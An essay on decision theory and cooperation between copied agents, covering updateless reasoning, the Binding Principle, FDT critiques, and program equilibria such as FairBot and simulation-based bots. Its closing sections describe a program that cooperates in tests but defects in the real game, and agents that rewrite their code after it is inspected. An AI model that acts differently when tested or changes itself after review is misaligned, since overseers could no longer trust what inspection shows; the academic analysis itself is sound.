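Real agents have limited computing power, so they learn by calculating as well as by observing. Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, imagined Sandy, who bets with Omega on distant digits of pi that neither can predict. Omega can predict Sandy, and will bet only if it expects her to pay when she loses. When Sandy chooses her policy, she ignores the results of coin tosses but not the results of calculations. Once she calculates the digit and finds that she lost, she stops considering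 the case in which she won, so she refuses to pay. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet. Demski argued that she would therefore rewrite herself to ignore the results of calculations too, and choose a policy that covers every possible result.

But this requires Sandy to rely on what she believed before she calculated anything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost arbitrary, so it is questionable whether the agent should keep the commitments it would have made then. They suggest extra conditions on the agent's beliefs that might solve this problem, but have not yet proved a theorem for such agents.

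## Should an agent that cannot bind itself act as if it had?

An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made earlier, whether or not it made them. A causal reasoner that never had the chance to bind itself could do the same and cooperate with its copy because it would have committed to that earlier if it could. Causal theorists generally think this would be irrational. They still have to explain why agents that follow their theory correctly get 1 each, even though they can see that agents of another kind get 2.

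### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne face a similar question about Eve, who loses the Garden of Eden in the Satan's Apple problem because she can't commit herself to stopping. They blame her situation, not her theory of choice. Meacham generalizes their answer into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position.

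The rule needs a restriction, because it would otherwise excuse a theory on which agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. Meacham suggests limiting the rule to theories whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current beliefs, values and options.

He still rejects the principle, because a problem with binding acts is a different problem from the original. He draws support from an older debate about randomising. In Gibbard and Harper's story Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a highly reliable prediction of where he will go. If the man follows causal decision theory, any reason to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus, and vice versa, so he will regret either choice as soon as he makes it.

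Some causal theorists answer that the man could toss a coin. Philosophers call this a mixed act, a decision to let a chance device choose between the available acts. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving, and the instability goes away. A defender of CDT might then claim that such problems don't count against the theory if they arise only for agents who can't perform mixed acts. Meacham finds this implausible. In the original story the man is almost certain to die, and a coin that Death can't predict puts him in a much better position. Even if CDT gives good advice in that case, its advice in the original story is no better.

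Reed Richter's longer version of the story shows the parallel with binding. The man starts between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him. As he approaches one city, he grows more confident that Death is there, so he turns back towards the other. He goes back and forth like this for four hours, then hurries to whichever city is closer. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and keep walking. Under the Binding Principle, CDT is not at fault for the wasted hours, even though he wastes them by following it.

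Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no agent, whatever its theory, could avoid that result without binding itself. This doesn't help causal theorists with copies, because evidential and functional reasoners cooperate in the twin dilemma without binding themselves.

Schwarz also sees the parallel with randomising but takes the other side. He argued in 2015 that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, so he is open to the idea that they also need to be able to bind themselves. That ability would have many uses, such as making threats and assurances credible. But his suggestion is about what an ideal agent can do, and an agent that cannot bind itself still needs advice.

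### Who gets rich when everyone can bind

The Binding Principle also makes it harder for causal theorists to answer one-boxers who ask why two-boxers aren't rich. Causal theorists often reply that evidential reasoners can end up poor too. For example, if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, evidential and causal reasoners all take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000.

Arntzenius found a case in which evidential reasoners do worse than causal ones. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. Whether it is told that it will win or lose, an evidential reasoner prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them gains $1 more and a losing bet loses $1 less. It therefore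 bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 overall. A causal reasoner ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

An evidential reasoner that could bind itself would avoid both losses. Before looking, it would commit to taking one box, and before hearing the predictor, to backing the Yankees. The Binding Principle therefore excuses EDT in these two cases. It doesn't excuse CDT in the version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction is made before the player is born, because a causal reasoner takes both boxes there even if it can bind itself. Meacham concludes that anyone who accepts the principle should find the argument from riches a more persuasive case for EDT over CDT.

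The same is true of two causal reasoners built to the same design. They get 1 each in the twin dilemma no matter how easily they can bind themselves, so the principle can't be used to excuse their theory.

A critic might construct a matching case against EDT, in which an evidential reasoner comes into existence already knowing what both boxes contain. It will take both and probably end up poor, even if it can bind itself. Meacham replies that the argument from riches works against a theory only if its followers can expect beforehand to end up richer by choosing differently. This reasoner never had that expectation, because it always knew what was in the boxes.

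### Cohesive decision theory

To show that a theory can avoid these disasters without binding, Meacham constructs one that tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. He calls it cohesive decision theory. It scores each comprehensive strategy, a policy that covers every decision problem the agent could meet, by its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

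Here CS is the proposition that the agent follows the strategy, the wᵢ are the ways the world might be, ic gives the agent's initial credences (its degrees of belief), and iu gives its initial utilities. The colon can be read evidentially or causally. In the evidential version, ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial probability of wᵢ given that the agent follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability wᵢ would have if the agent followed the strategy. The agent finds a strategy with the highest score and performs the act it specifies for the present problem.

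Under the theory, the agent can still act on what it has learned, because a strategy can specify different acts for different beliefs, such as carrying an umbrella when rain seems likely. But the agent always compares strategies from the same standpoint.

Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory has odd consequences of its own. For example, an alcoholic may like the atmosphere of her local bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Under evidential decision theory she should stay at home, but under cohesive decision theory she should go. This is because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the formula leaves out the chance that she will fail to follow that strategy.

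It also matters which credences count as initial. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first ones the agent happened to have, and prefers the credences it ought to have with no evidence, which philosophers call ur-priors. Under the evidential version of the theory, the reasoner that came into existence knowing what was in the boxes should take both if its own first credences count as initial, but only one if the theory uses ur-priors, which don't include that knowledge.

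The two versions lead to different choices when two agents wake up already copied. In the evidential version, if one agent follows a cooperative strategy, that is evidence that the other does too, so the strategy is worth 2 and the agent cooperates. In the causal version, nothing the agent does at any point in its life affects the other player, so defecting is still worth 1 more than cooperating. A causal reasoner that acts as if it had bound itself will therefore cooperate only if binding itself at some earlier time would have influenced the other player.

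Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences and not by its current ones. He answers that the question assumes what it needs to prove if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. He judges a theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct. DiGiovanni presses the objection with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the earlier self gains if the predictor expects the later self to take one box, but the later self, who can already see the money, gains nothing by doing so. He sees no independent reason to judge the later self's success from any perspective but its own. He doesn't think the ordinary practice of following through on intentions gives such a reason, because usually either nothing relevant has changed since the agent formed the intention, or forming it was a decision that already fixed the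 later behaviour.

In a footnote, Meacham extends the theory to coordinate different agents as well as one agent's acts at different times. A global strategy (GCS) assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and each agent does its part in the global strategy with the highest score:

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) × Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

The formula assumes a single correct ur-prior for everyone. Since the agent may not know which one is correct, cr(oupᵢ) is its current credence that oupᵢ is, and u gives its current utilities.

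This version seems suited to copies, but it uses the utilities of the agent doing the calculation, so selfish copies can fail to coordinate. Each most prefers a global strategy in which it defects and the other cooperates, since that gives it 3. If each calculates its own favourite strategy and plays its part in it, both defect. They do better if a global strategy can distinguish them only as "the original" and "the duplicate", and neither knows which it is. Assigning them different acts is then worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 to each, while assigning cooperation to both is worth 2.

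### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

Other philosophers had already proposed theories under which an agent sometimes does not choose the act with the best consequences. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves given what others do, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. He assumed that people can partly see one another's dispositions, so constrained maximisers get chances to cooperate that straightforward ones miss. He argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that acts which express a rational disposition are themselves rational.

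In the twin dilemma, a cooperative disposition is better only if people can read each other well enough. Suppose a partner judges a player's disposition correctly with probability d, and cooperates only if he judges the player to be cooperative. A player who cooperates expects 2d. A player who defects expects 3(1 − d) + d, or 3 − 2d. The cooperative disposition therefore has the higher expected payoff if d is above 0.75. This is also Lewis's threshold for these payoffs, because the partner's judgement works like a prediction in Newcomb's problem.

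Copies in separate rooms can't see each other's dispositions. If both were constrained maximisers when they woke up, each would expect the other to cooperate, so both would cooperate. But a causal reasoner in one of the rooms gains nothing by becoming a constrained maximiser, because its copy won't see the change.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice concerns a single agent over time. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees what it will want later and adopts only plans it will be willing to carry out. To follow any other plan, it has to give something up for a device that binds it. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if some steps look bad when it reaches them. If a resolute chooser planned to cooperate before being copied, it and its copy would each receive 2, and would keep whatever a causal reasoner would have given up to bind itself.

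Philosophers still debate whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. Others evaluate methods of deliberation instead of single acts, and argue that it is rational to follow a beneficial method even when it requires a choice against one's preferences.

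Resolute choice depends on an earlier plan, which an agent that wakes up already copied may not have. Meacham stresses that cohesive decision theory needs no plans, willpower, foresight or previous commitment. But in Satan's Apple it only permits Eve to stop after some number of pieces, whereas Gauthier's and McClennen's theories require her to stop if she has planned to.

Copying creates a further problem for any theory that ties an agent to its own earlier plans. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden imagines a teletransporter that vaporises a woman, Pre, and creates two exact duplicates of her, Lefty and Righty. Philosophers disagree about whether Lefty, Righty, both or neither is the same person as Pre. Hedden argues that we can know what Lefty ought to believe without settling this, because only her present evidence matters. In his view, a person's past beliefs have no more direct authority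 over her present ones than other people's beliefs do.

Hedden's paper is about belief, but plans raise the same question. Suppose Pre planned to cooperate and did nothing to bind her duplicates. If people must carry out only their own plans, Lefty would have to solve the problem of personal identity before knowing whether to cooperate. One could say instead that Lefty inherits Pre's plans by being psychologically continuous with her. Hedden considers a similar proposal for beliefs and asks why such continuity should affect what someone ought to believe. Meacham's ur-priors avoid the difficulty because they don't belong to any particular earlier person.

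### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Causal theorists reply, without relying on the Binding Principle, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it, as with Parfit's drug. On their view, a bound cooperator receives the 2 because it bound itself in time, not because it cooperates. Gauthier denied that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

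The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defends the separation in a comment on Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act, though people expect it to. Easwaran compares this with the conflict between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which judges the rules people follow.

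In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a blackmail case to defend the ordinary judgement about acts. The victim can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since the blackmailer has already made the threat and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

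Schwarz also notes that among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better, while people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats. He agrees that the lifetime comparison matters to an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, but he thinks the engineer could also give a causal reasoner the right motives. One that cares about its twin will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay blackmail. Schwarz himself would build a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others.

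The distinction between dispositions and acts works less well for an agent that wakes up already copied. By causal standards, acquiring a cooperative disposition after the copying is as bad as cooperating, so the payoff of 2 would not be a reward for any earlier rational choice. The agent's designer should have made it cooperative, but the agent itself can only defect and receive 1, knowing that two cooperators in the same rooms would each have received 2.

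An agent already disposed to cooperate, however, would have a copy with the same disposition, and both would receive 2. A causal theorist would call them lucky and advise each to get rid of the disposition if it could.

### Fair problems

If we judge dispositions by their outcomes, we have to say which decision problems count. In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon gives a million dollars to people it believes would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and committed one-boxers end up with $1,000. Schwarz expects defenders of FDT to call this unfair but sees no grounds for the complaint, since the demon in the original problem gives the million to people it believes to be one-boxers.

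Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem it is facing. Newcomb's original problem meets these conditions, but the Revenge does not, because the money depends on what the player would do in a different problem. Everyone, including an FDT agent, takes both boxes in the Revenge, and no choice there would get a committed one-boxer the million.

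A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives a more general defence. An opponent of FDT had imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. The commenter answers that for any theory, one can imagine a being that murders the theory's followers and rewards everyone else. Such cases therefore can't help us choose between theories.

This defence succeeds against the torturing government, but Schwarz's case raises a more practical question, because an agent choosing a disposition for life has to prepare for unfair problems as well as fair ones. We can use the notion of a fair problem to identify which losses reflect badly on a theory's reasoning, but not to work out which disposition will do best in a given world. The twin dilemma is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the players' payoffs depend only on their choices.

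Schwarz has another case, Procreation, that is harder to dismiss as unfair. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

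FDT agents do worse only if we compare people who exist, and that comparison is open to question because the man in the example cares about existing. If every generation followed CDT, nobody in his position would have children, and the happy causal reasoner would not have been born. But a causal reasoner whose father followed FDT gets both existence and a happy life. He benefits as a lone defector would from a cooperating twin, but unlike a twin, he can get this outcome because he doesn't share his father's decision procedure.

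### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT's advice about acts is Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. It can see a live bomb in Left that will burn it to death if it takes that box. Schmied restates the case to remove some ambiguities. Right contains a harmless glitter bomb that will take the agent a few hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the live bomb in Left if it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take Right. If it predicted that the agent would take Left, it left that box empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

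Under FDT, the agent should take Left and burn. Judged before the prediction, the policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death and otherwise has no downside, while the policy of taking Right almost guarantees the cleaning. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent considers burning to death more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. But the agent can see the bomb, so causal and evidential reasoners both take Right.

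Defenders of FDT reply that we should judge a policy by its average result across all the cases in the problem, including those in which the agent sees no bomb. They think that pointing to the one agent that burns is like criticising a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* adds that critics overlook how the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

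These replies explain why an agent would want to have the policy, but critics ask why it should carry the policy out while looking at a bomb. One reader of Schmied's essay suggested that the agent assume it is only the predictor's simulation, which would give it a reason to take Left for the real agent's sake. But Schmied doesn't say that the predictor used a simulation in this version of the problem, so that answer isn't always available.

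MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately. Schmied calls this "Global CDT", because it applies causal reasoning to acts, rules, dispositions and personalities. In Bomb, the best act is to take Right, but the best disposition to have had when the predictor made its forecast was a disposition to take Left. Schmied objects that the proposal splits up what should be a single idea, acting as one would have precommitted to act. The proposal also seems to fail in a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a deterministic process instead of a fair coin. Once the agent knows the result, it knows that the other result was never possible, so it gives no weight to what a disposition to pay would have earned had that result occurred.

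Under MacAskill's proposal, an agent that wakes up already copied gets the same advice at every level it can still affect, because the act of cooperating and the disposition to cooperate each lower its payoff by 1.

Bomb is weaker evidence against cooperating with copies than against FDT as a whole. The agent in Bomb sees that it is in the one case where its policy turns out badly, whereas a cooperating copy sees no such evidence. If the copies are exact, that case cannot arise, because both make the same choice. An agent can also take Right in Bomb and cooperate with a twin without contradiction, as an evidential reasoner does.

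### Can self-modification justify acting updatelessly?

Some defenders of updateless reasoning have tried to derive it from reflective consistency. An agent that expected counterfactual mugging tomorrow would rewrite itself today to pay, and they conclude that the right theory must already tell it to pay.

This argument doesn't extend to problems that were settled before anyone could prepare for them. Suppose the toss happened a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green on the other result. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so no one has ever had an incentive to become someone who pays in this case. In 2010, a supporter of the argument accepted that people therefore shouldn't pay. The supporter later gave up that conclusion, partly because we would never have existed if the coin had landed the other way, and Omega could still have acted on a prediction of what we would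 do. People who would exist only under a green sky would reason as we do, so they would refuse too.

The same supporter also came to think that updating on one's own existence can lead to absurd choices. An agent wakes in the year 2100, and Omega hands it a button that will kill it horribly if pressed. Omega does this either because humanity flourished and it predicted the agent would press, or because humanity died out and it predicted the agent wouldn't. An agent that updates in the simplest way reasons that if it presses, humanity has almost certainly survived, so it presses. An updateless agent sees that its policy affects only in which of these cases it gets the button and whether it dies, so it doesn't press. A causal reasoner doesn't press either, because pressing can't change what happened to humanity. The example therefore counts only against combining updating with evidential reasoning.

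Agents can have other reasons to act updatelessly, and these support different behaviour. The table compares them for a causal reasoner that wakes up already copied.

| Ground for acting updatelessly | What the agent does in counterfactual mugging | What the ground implies after the copying |
|---|---|---|
| It made a general commitment as early as it could | Pays if it made the commitment before the toss | Defect, because the commitment came too late to affect the copy |
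| It cares about worlds that did not come about | Pays for the sake of those worlds | Nothing, because the copy is in this world and the agent doesn't care about it |
| It suspects that it is in Omega's simulation | Pays so that the real agent gets the money | Nothing, if it knows that both players are real |
| It finds the rival theories unacceptable | Pays because updateless theory says so | Cooperate |

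Only an agent with the last of these grounds has a reason to cooperate, and it gets that reason by giving up causal decision theory. It also faces the open questions about updateless theories, such as which prior to use and whether to ignore the results of calculations.

Schmied proposes keeping the behaviour but dropping the claim that it is rational in the usual sense. Schmied recommends "the great commitment", a decision made now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. "Commitment theory" would study what this commitment covers, while decision theory would study which acts are rational. A person who takes Left in Bomb would be acting out of loyalty to an earlier self. Schmied thinks this is psychologically possible, much as people get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Some readers said they would pay a few hundred dollars to keep an old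 commitment but would not burn to death for one.

Schmied presents this as an easier way to explain FDT's advice, not as the final truth about it. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected to giving up the word "rational" so soon. Dai would first want to rule out a more elegant account on which people should always do what is rational.

Yudkowsky objected that a causal reasoner who makes the great commitment becomes Son of CDT, not an FDT agent. Schmied answers that the difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to distinguish the two. That may be true of people, but it isn't true of an agent that was copied before it could commit, because its copy perfectly matches its earlier self.

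Schmied, however, concluded in a discussion with readers that cooperating with a twin depends only on how an agent works out what would happen if it chose differently, which is where causal and evidential theories disagree. Whether the agent should act on what it knows now or on what it would have committed to before is a separate question, and the twin dilemma doesn't test it. An evidential reasoner that has never committed itself to anything cooperates with its copy, while a causal reasoner defects even if it keeps every commitment it would have made since waking up.

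## Can copies cooperate by reading each other's code?

Two causal reasoners that find they have already been copied defect, because neither can affect what the other does. But if each can read the other's code before moving, an agent's code influences the other's move. An agent that can still choose its code then has a causal reason to choose code that brings about cooperation.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

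Game theorists study this possibility with program games. Alice and Bob each submit a computer program, which receives the other's program as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one, given what the other submitted. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described such programs in the 1980s.

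In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. Suppose neither cares about the other's town. In tens of thousands of units, each fund gets 4 if both spend on the climate and 3 if both clean up their towns. If only one spends on the climate, that fund gets 2 and the other gets 5. Subtracting 2 from every figure gives the payoffs of the twin dilemma.

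The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Bob submits this matching program, Alice has three kinds of reply.

| Alice submits | Her program's move | Bob's program's move | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching program | cooperate | cooperate | 2 |
| Another program, which cooperates with Bob's | cooperate | defect | 0 |
| Another program, which defects against Bob's | defect | defect | 1 |

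If either Alice or Bob submits the matching program, the other does best by submitting it too, so the pair is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against such a program.

Alice can work this out using only causal decision theory, because Bob's program reads hers and so her choice of program causally affects his program's move. Suppose she thinks Bob will submit the matching program with probability s, and will otherwise submit a program that always cooperates or one that always defects. If Bob submits the matching program, she gets 2 by matching and 1 by submitting a program that always defects. If he submits either of the others, the matching program defects too, so both choices give her the same payoff. Matching therefore gains her s on average, and she prefers it whenever s is above zero.

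Two causal reasoners that are already copies can reason in the same way. As before, either would lose 1 by rewriting itself to cooperate unconditionally. But either can gain by installing the matching program, a kind of conditional commitment, if the other will read its code before moving.

The matching program defects against any program that differs from it by even one character. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an extra comment or a different programming language would be enough. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone would have to work out the list in advance. Exact copies pass the test at first, but they would stop cooperating if someone fixed a bug in only one of them.

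### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can describe programs because every program can be coded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the most any opponent can get is 2.

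The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. About 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

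The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this using Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first finds it and cooperates. The same holds with the two reversed.
2. A proof of P would give each FairBot the proof it needs. So if P is provable, P is true.
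3. Peano arithmetic can itself prove step 2, because that step follows from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose S is provable. Then Peano arithmetic can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this fact with S gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
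2. We already know that if their cooperation is provable, they cooperate. So if S is provable, both cooperate.
3. That is exactly what S asserts, so we have now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, both FairBots cooperate.

This argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot searches for proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two copies of this program play each other, the same argument shows that both find a proof of defection and defect, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot.

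Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, the program made by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that FairBot defects and the mirror program cooperates. The same swap turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

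FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### FairBots with limited resources

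The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch's version considers only proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program cooperates is longer than k characters. But Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these FairBots cooperate once k is large enough.

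The two programs don't have to be alike. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof of its opponent's cooperation within a limit that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

Finding the proof may still take far too long. A program that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first. If both programs began with the proof that they will cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But trying likely proofs first doesn't help if the opponent's code is hard to analyse. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that it may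 be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Simulating the other program

A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. If two programs both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this problem with a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it. If ε is 1%, this takes 99 simulations on average.

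Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent that always defects against the program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This average is 1.02 if ε is 1%, and it exceeds the 2 that the opponent would get by cooperating only if ε is above 1/2.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program also cooperates with FairBot, and with PrudentBot after a small adjustment. The matching program cooperates with none of them. Two programmers can therefore achieve cooperation without coordinating beforehand, even if one's program relies on proofs and the other's on simulation.

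Reading code makes other outcomes possible too. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could achieve by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on it. In the twin dilemma, that payoff is 1. In one equilibrium, for example, Alice's program always cooperates and Bob's cooperates three-quarters of the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 2.25.

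Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that only simulate each other could support the same range of outcomes. Games with three or more players are difficult because each program must simulate several others, and the simulations can multiply faster than they finish. In Cooper and colleagues' approach, the programs draw a random time step, then simulate the others only at earlier steps. If all the programs can see the same random numbers, equilibria between them can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player more than its minimum.

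Players can't reach some of these outcomes without shared random numbers. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates can each get 10 gold pieces by cooperating. But a pirate whose program uses private random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time averages more than 10.6, because the others' simulations don't always reveal the defection. The twin dilemma doesn't have this problem. A player there gets 1 if it defects, plus 2 if the other cooperates, and Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation works without shared random numbers in games whose payoffs add up this way.

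Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so these results don't establish which equilibrium players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which a program became more common if it earned more than the average. Every population in their main experiment ended in full cooperation. The result depends on which programs are available at the start, though, and when they added two more, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

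### The author and the program

In a program game, Alice and Bob each choose a program, which then plays for them. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we can therefore analyse the game without asking how a program should reason about an opponent that is reasoning about it. Only Alice and Bob need to be rational, not their programs. FairBot's code, for example, doesn't mention the payoffs.

Critch looks at the same game from the program's position at the moment of play. Two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. One has already proved that the other will cooperate. Printing "defect" would have no effect in the other room, so by causal reasoning the program should defect and get a payoff of 3.

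Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because no program can defect against a FairBot and have it cooperate. He adds that a FairBot benefits from its decision because the other program analyzes its code, which happens before the FairBot has computed the decision. He concludes that causal decision theory does not adequately describe how such programs interact.

This goes further than Soares and Fallenstein's argument that two identical agents cannot make different moves, since Critch rules out a lone defection by any program that Bob might submit. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that the code caused the other program's cooperation, while the move did not. On this view, once the other program has finished reading, defecting would have earned 3, even though no program could in fact have defected against a cooperating FairBot. The dispute about decision theory therefore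 returns when the programs play, in the same form as in the twin dilemma, but the people who submit the programs can choose them without settling it.

The authors do need to know how a program that follows each theory would fare. Suppose Bob submits FairBot and Alice submits a program that reasons causally when it plays and takes itself to be the actual player. Alice's program will defect, so FairBot will find no proof that it cooperates and will defect too, and Alice will get 1. A program that follows functional decision theory would cooperate with FairBot and get her 2, as long as FairBot could analyse its reasoning. An author who reasons causally therefore has a good causal reason to avoid submitting a program that does the same.

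This advice is useful only if someone actually chooses what to submit. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) calls people in Alice and Bob's position principals and allows that they may be hypothetical. A causal reasoner about to play can ask what a hypothetical principal would have submitted, but the answer gives it no reason to cooperate, because an imaginary choice has no effects.

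### Code that changes after inspection

Program equilibrium requires players built so that the code the opponent reads is the code that runs, and so that this code stays unchanged between the reading and the move. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens when these conditions fail. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. If both players can do this and neither randomises, the only possible outcomes of a program equilibrium are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

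One player who can deviate undetectably is enough to prevent cooperation in the twin dilemma. Suppose Alice can do this and Bob can't. If her program were going to cooperate, she could swap it for one that defects, gaining 1 without changing Bob's move. Her program must therefore defect in any equilibrium, and Bob can then guarantee himself 1 only by defecting too.

Testing a program's behaviour is less secure than reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can deviate undetectably on any input the opponent doesn't test. Alice could submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game, as long as the program can tell the tests from the game.

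An agent that can rewrite itself after its code is inspected can deviate without being detected. Suppose two causal reasoners each install the matching program at ten o'clock as their rule for the game, but each leaves a causal reasoner in charge of its code. They read each other's rules at eleven, have a chance to rewrite themselves at half past eleven, and play at noon.

By half past eleven, the agents have finished reading each other's code, so each is in the same position as a causal reasoner after the copying and does better by rewriting itself to defect. Both do, and each gets 1. Self-modification had let them set up cooperation at ten, and each would have gotten 2 if neither had been able to rewrite itself again after eleven.

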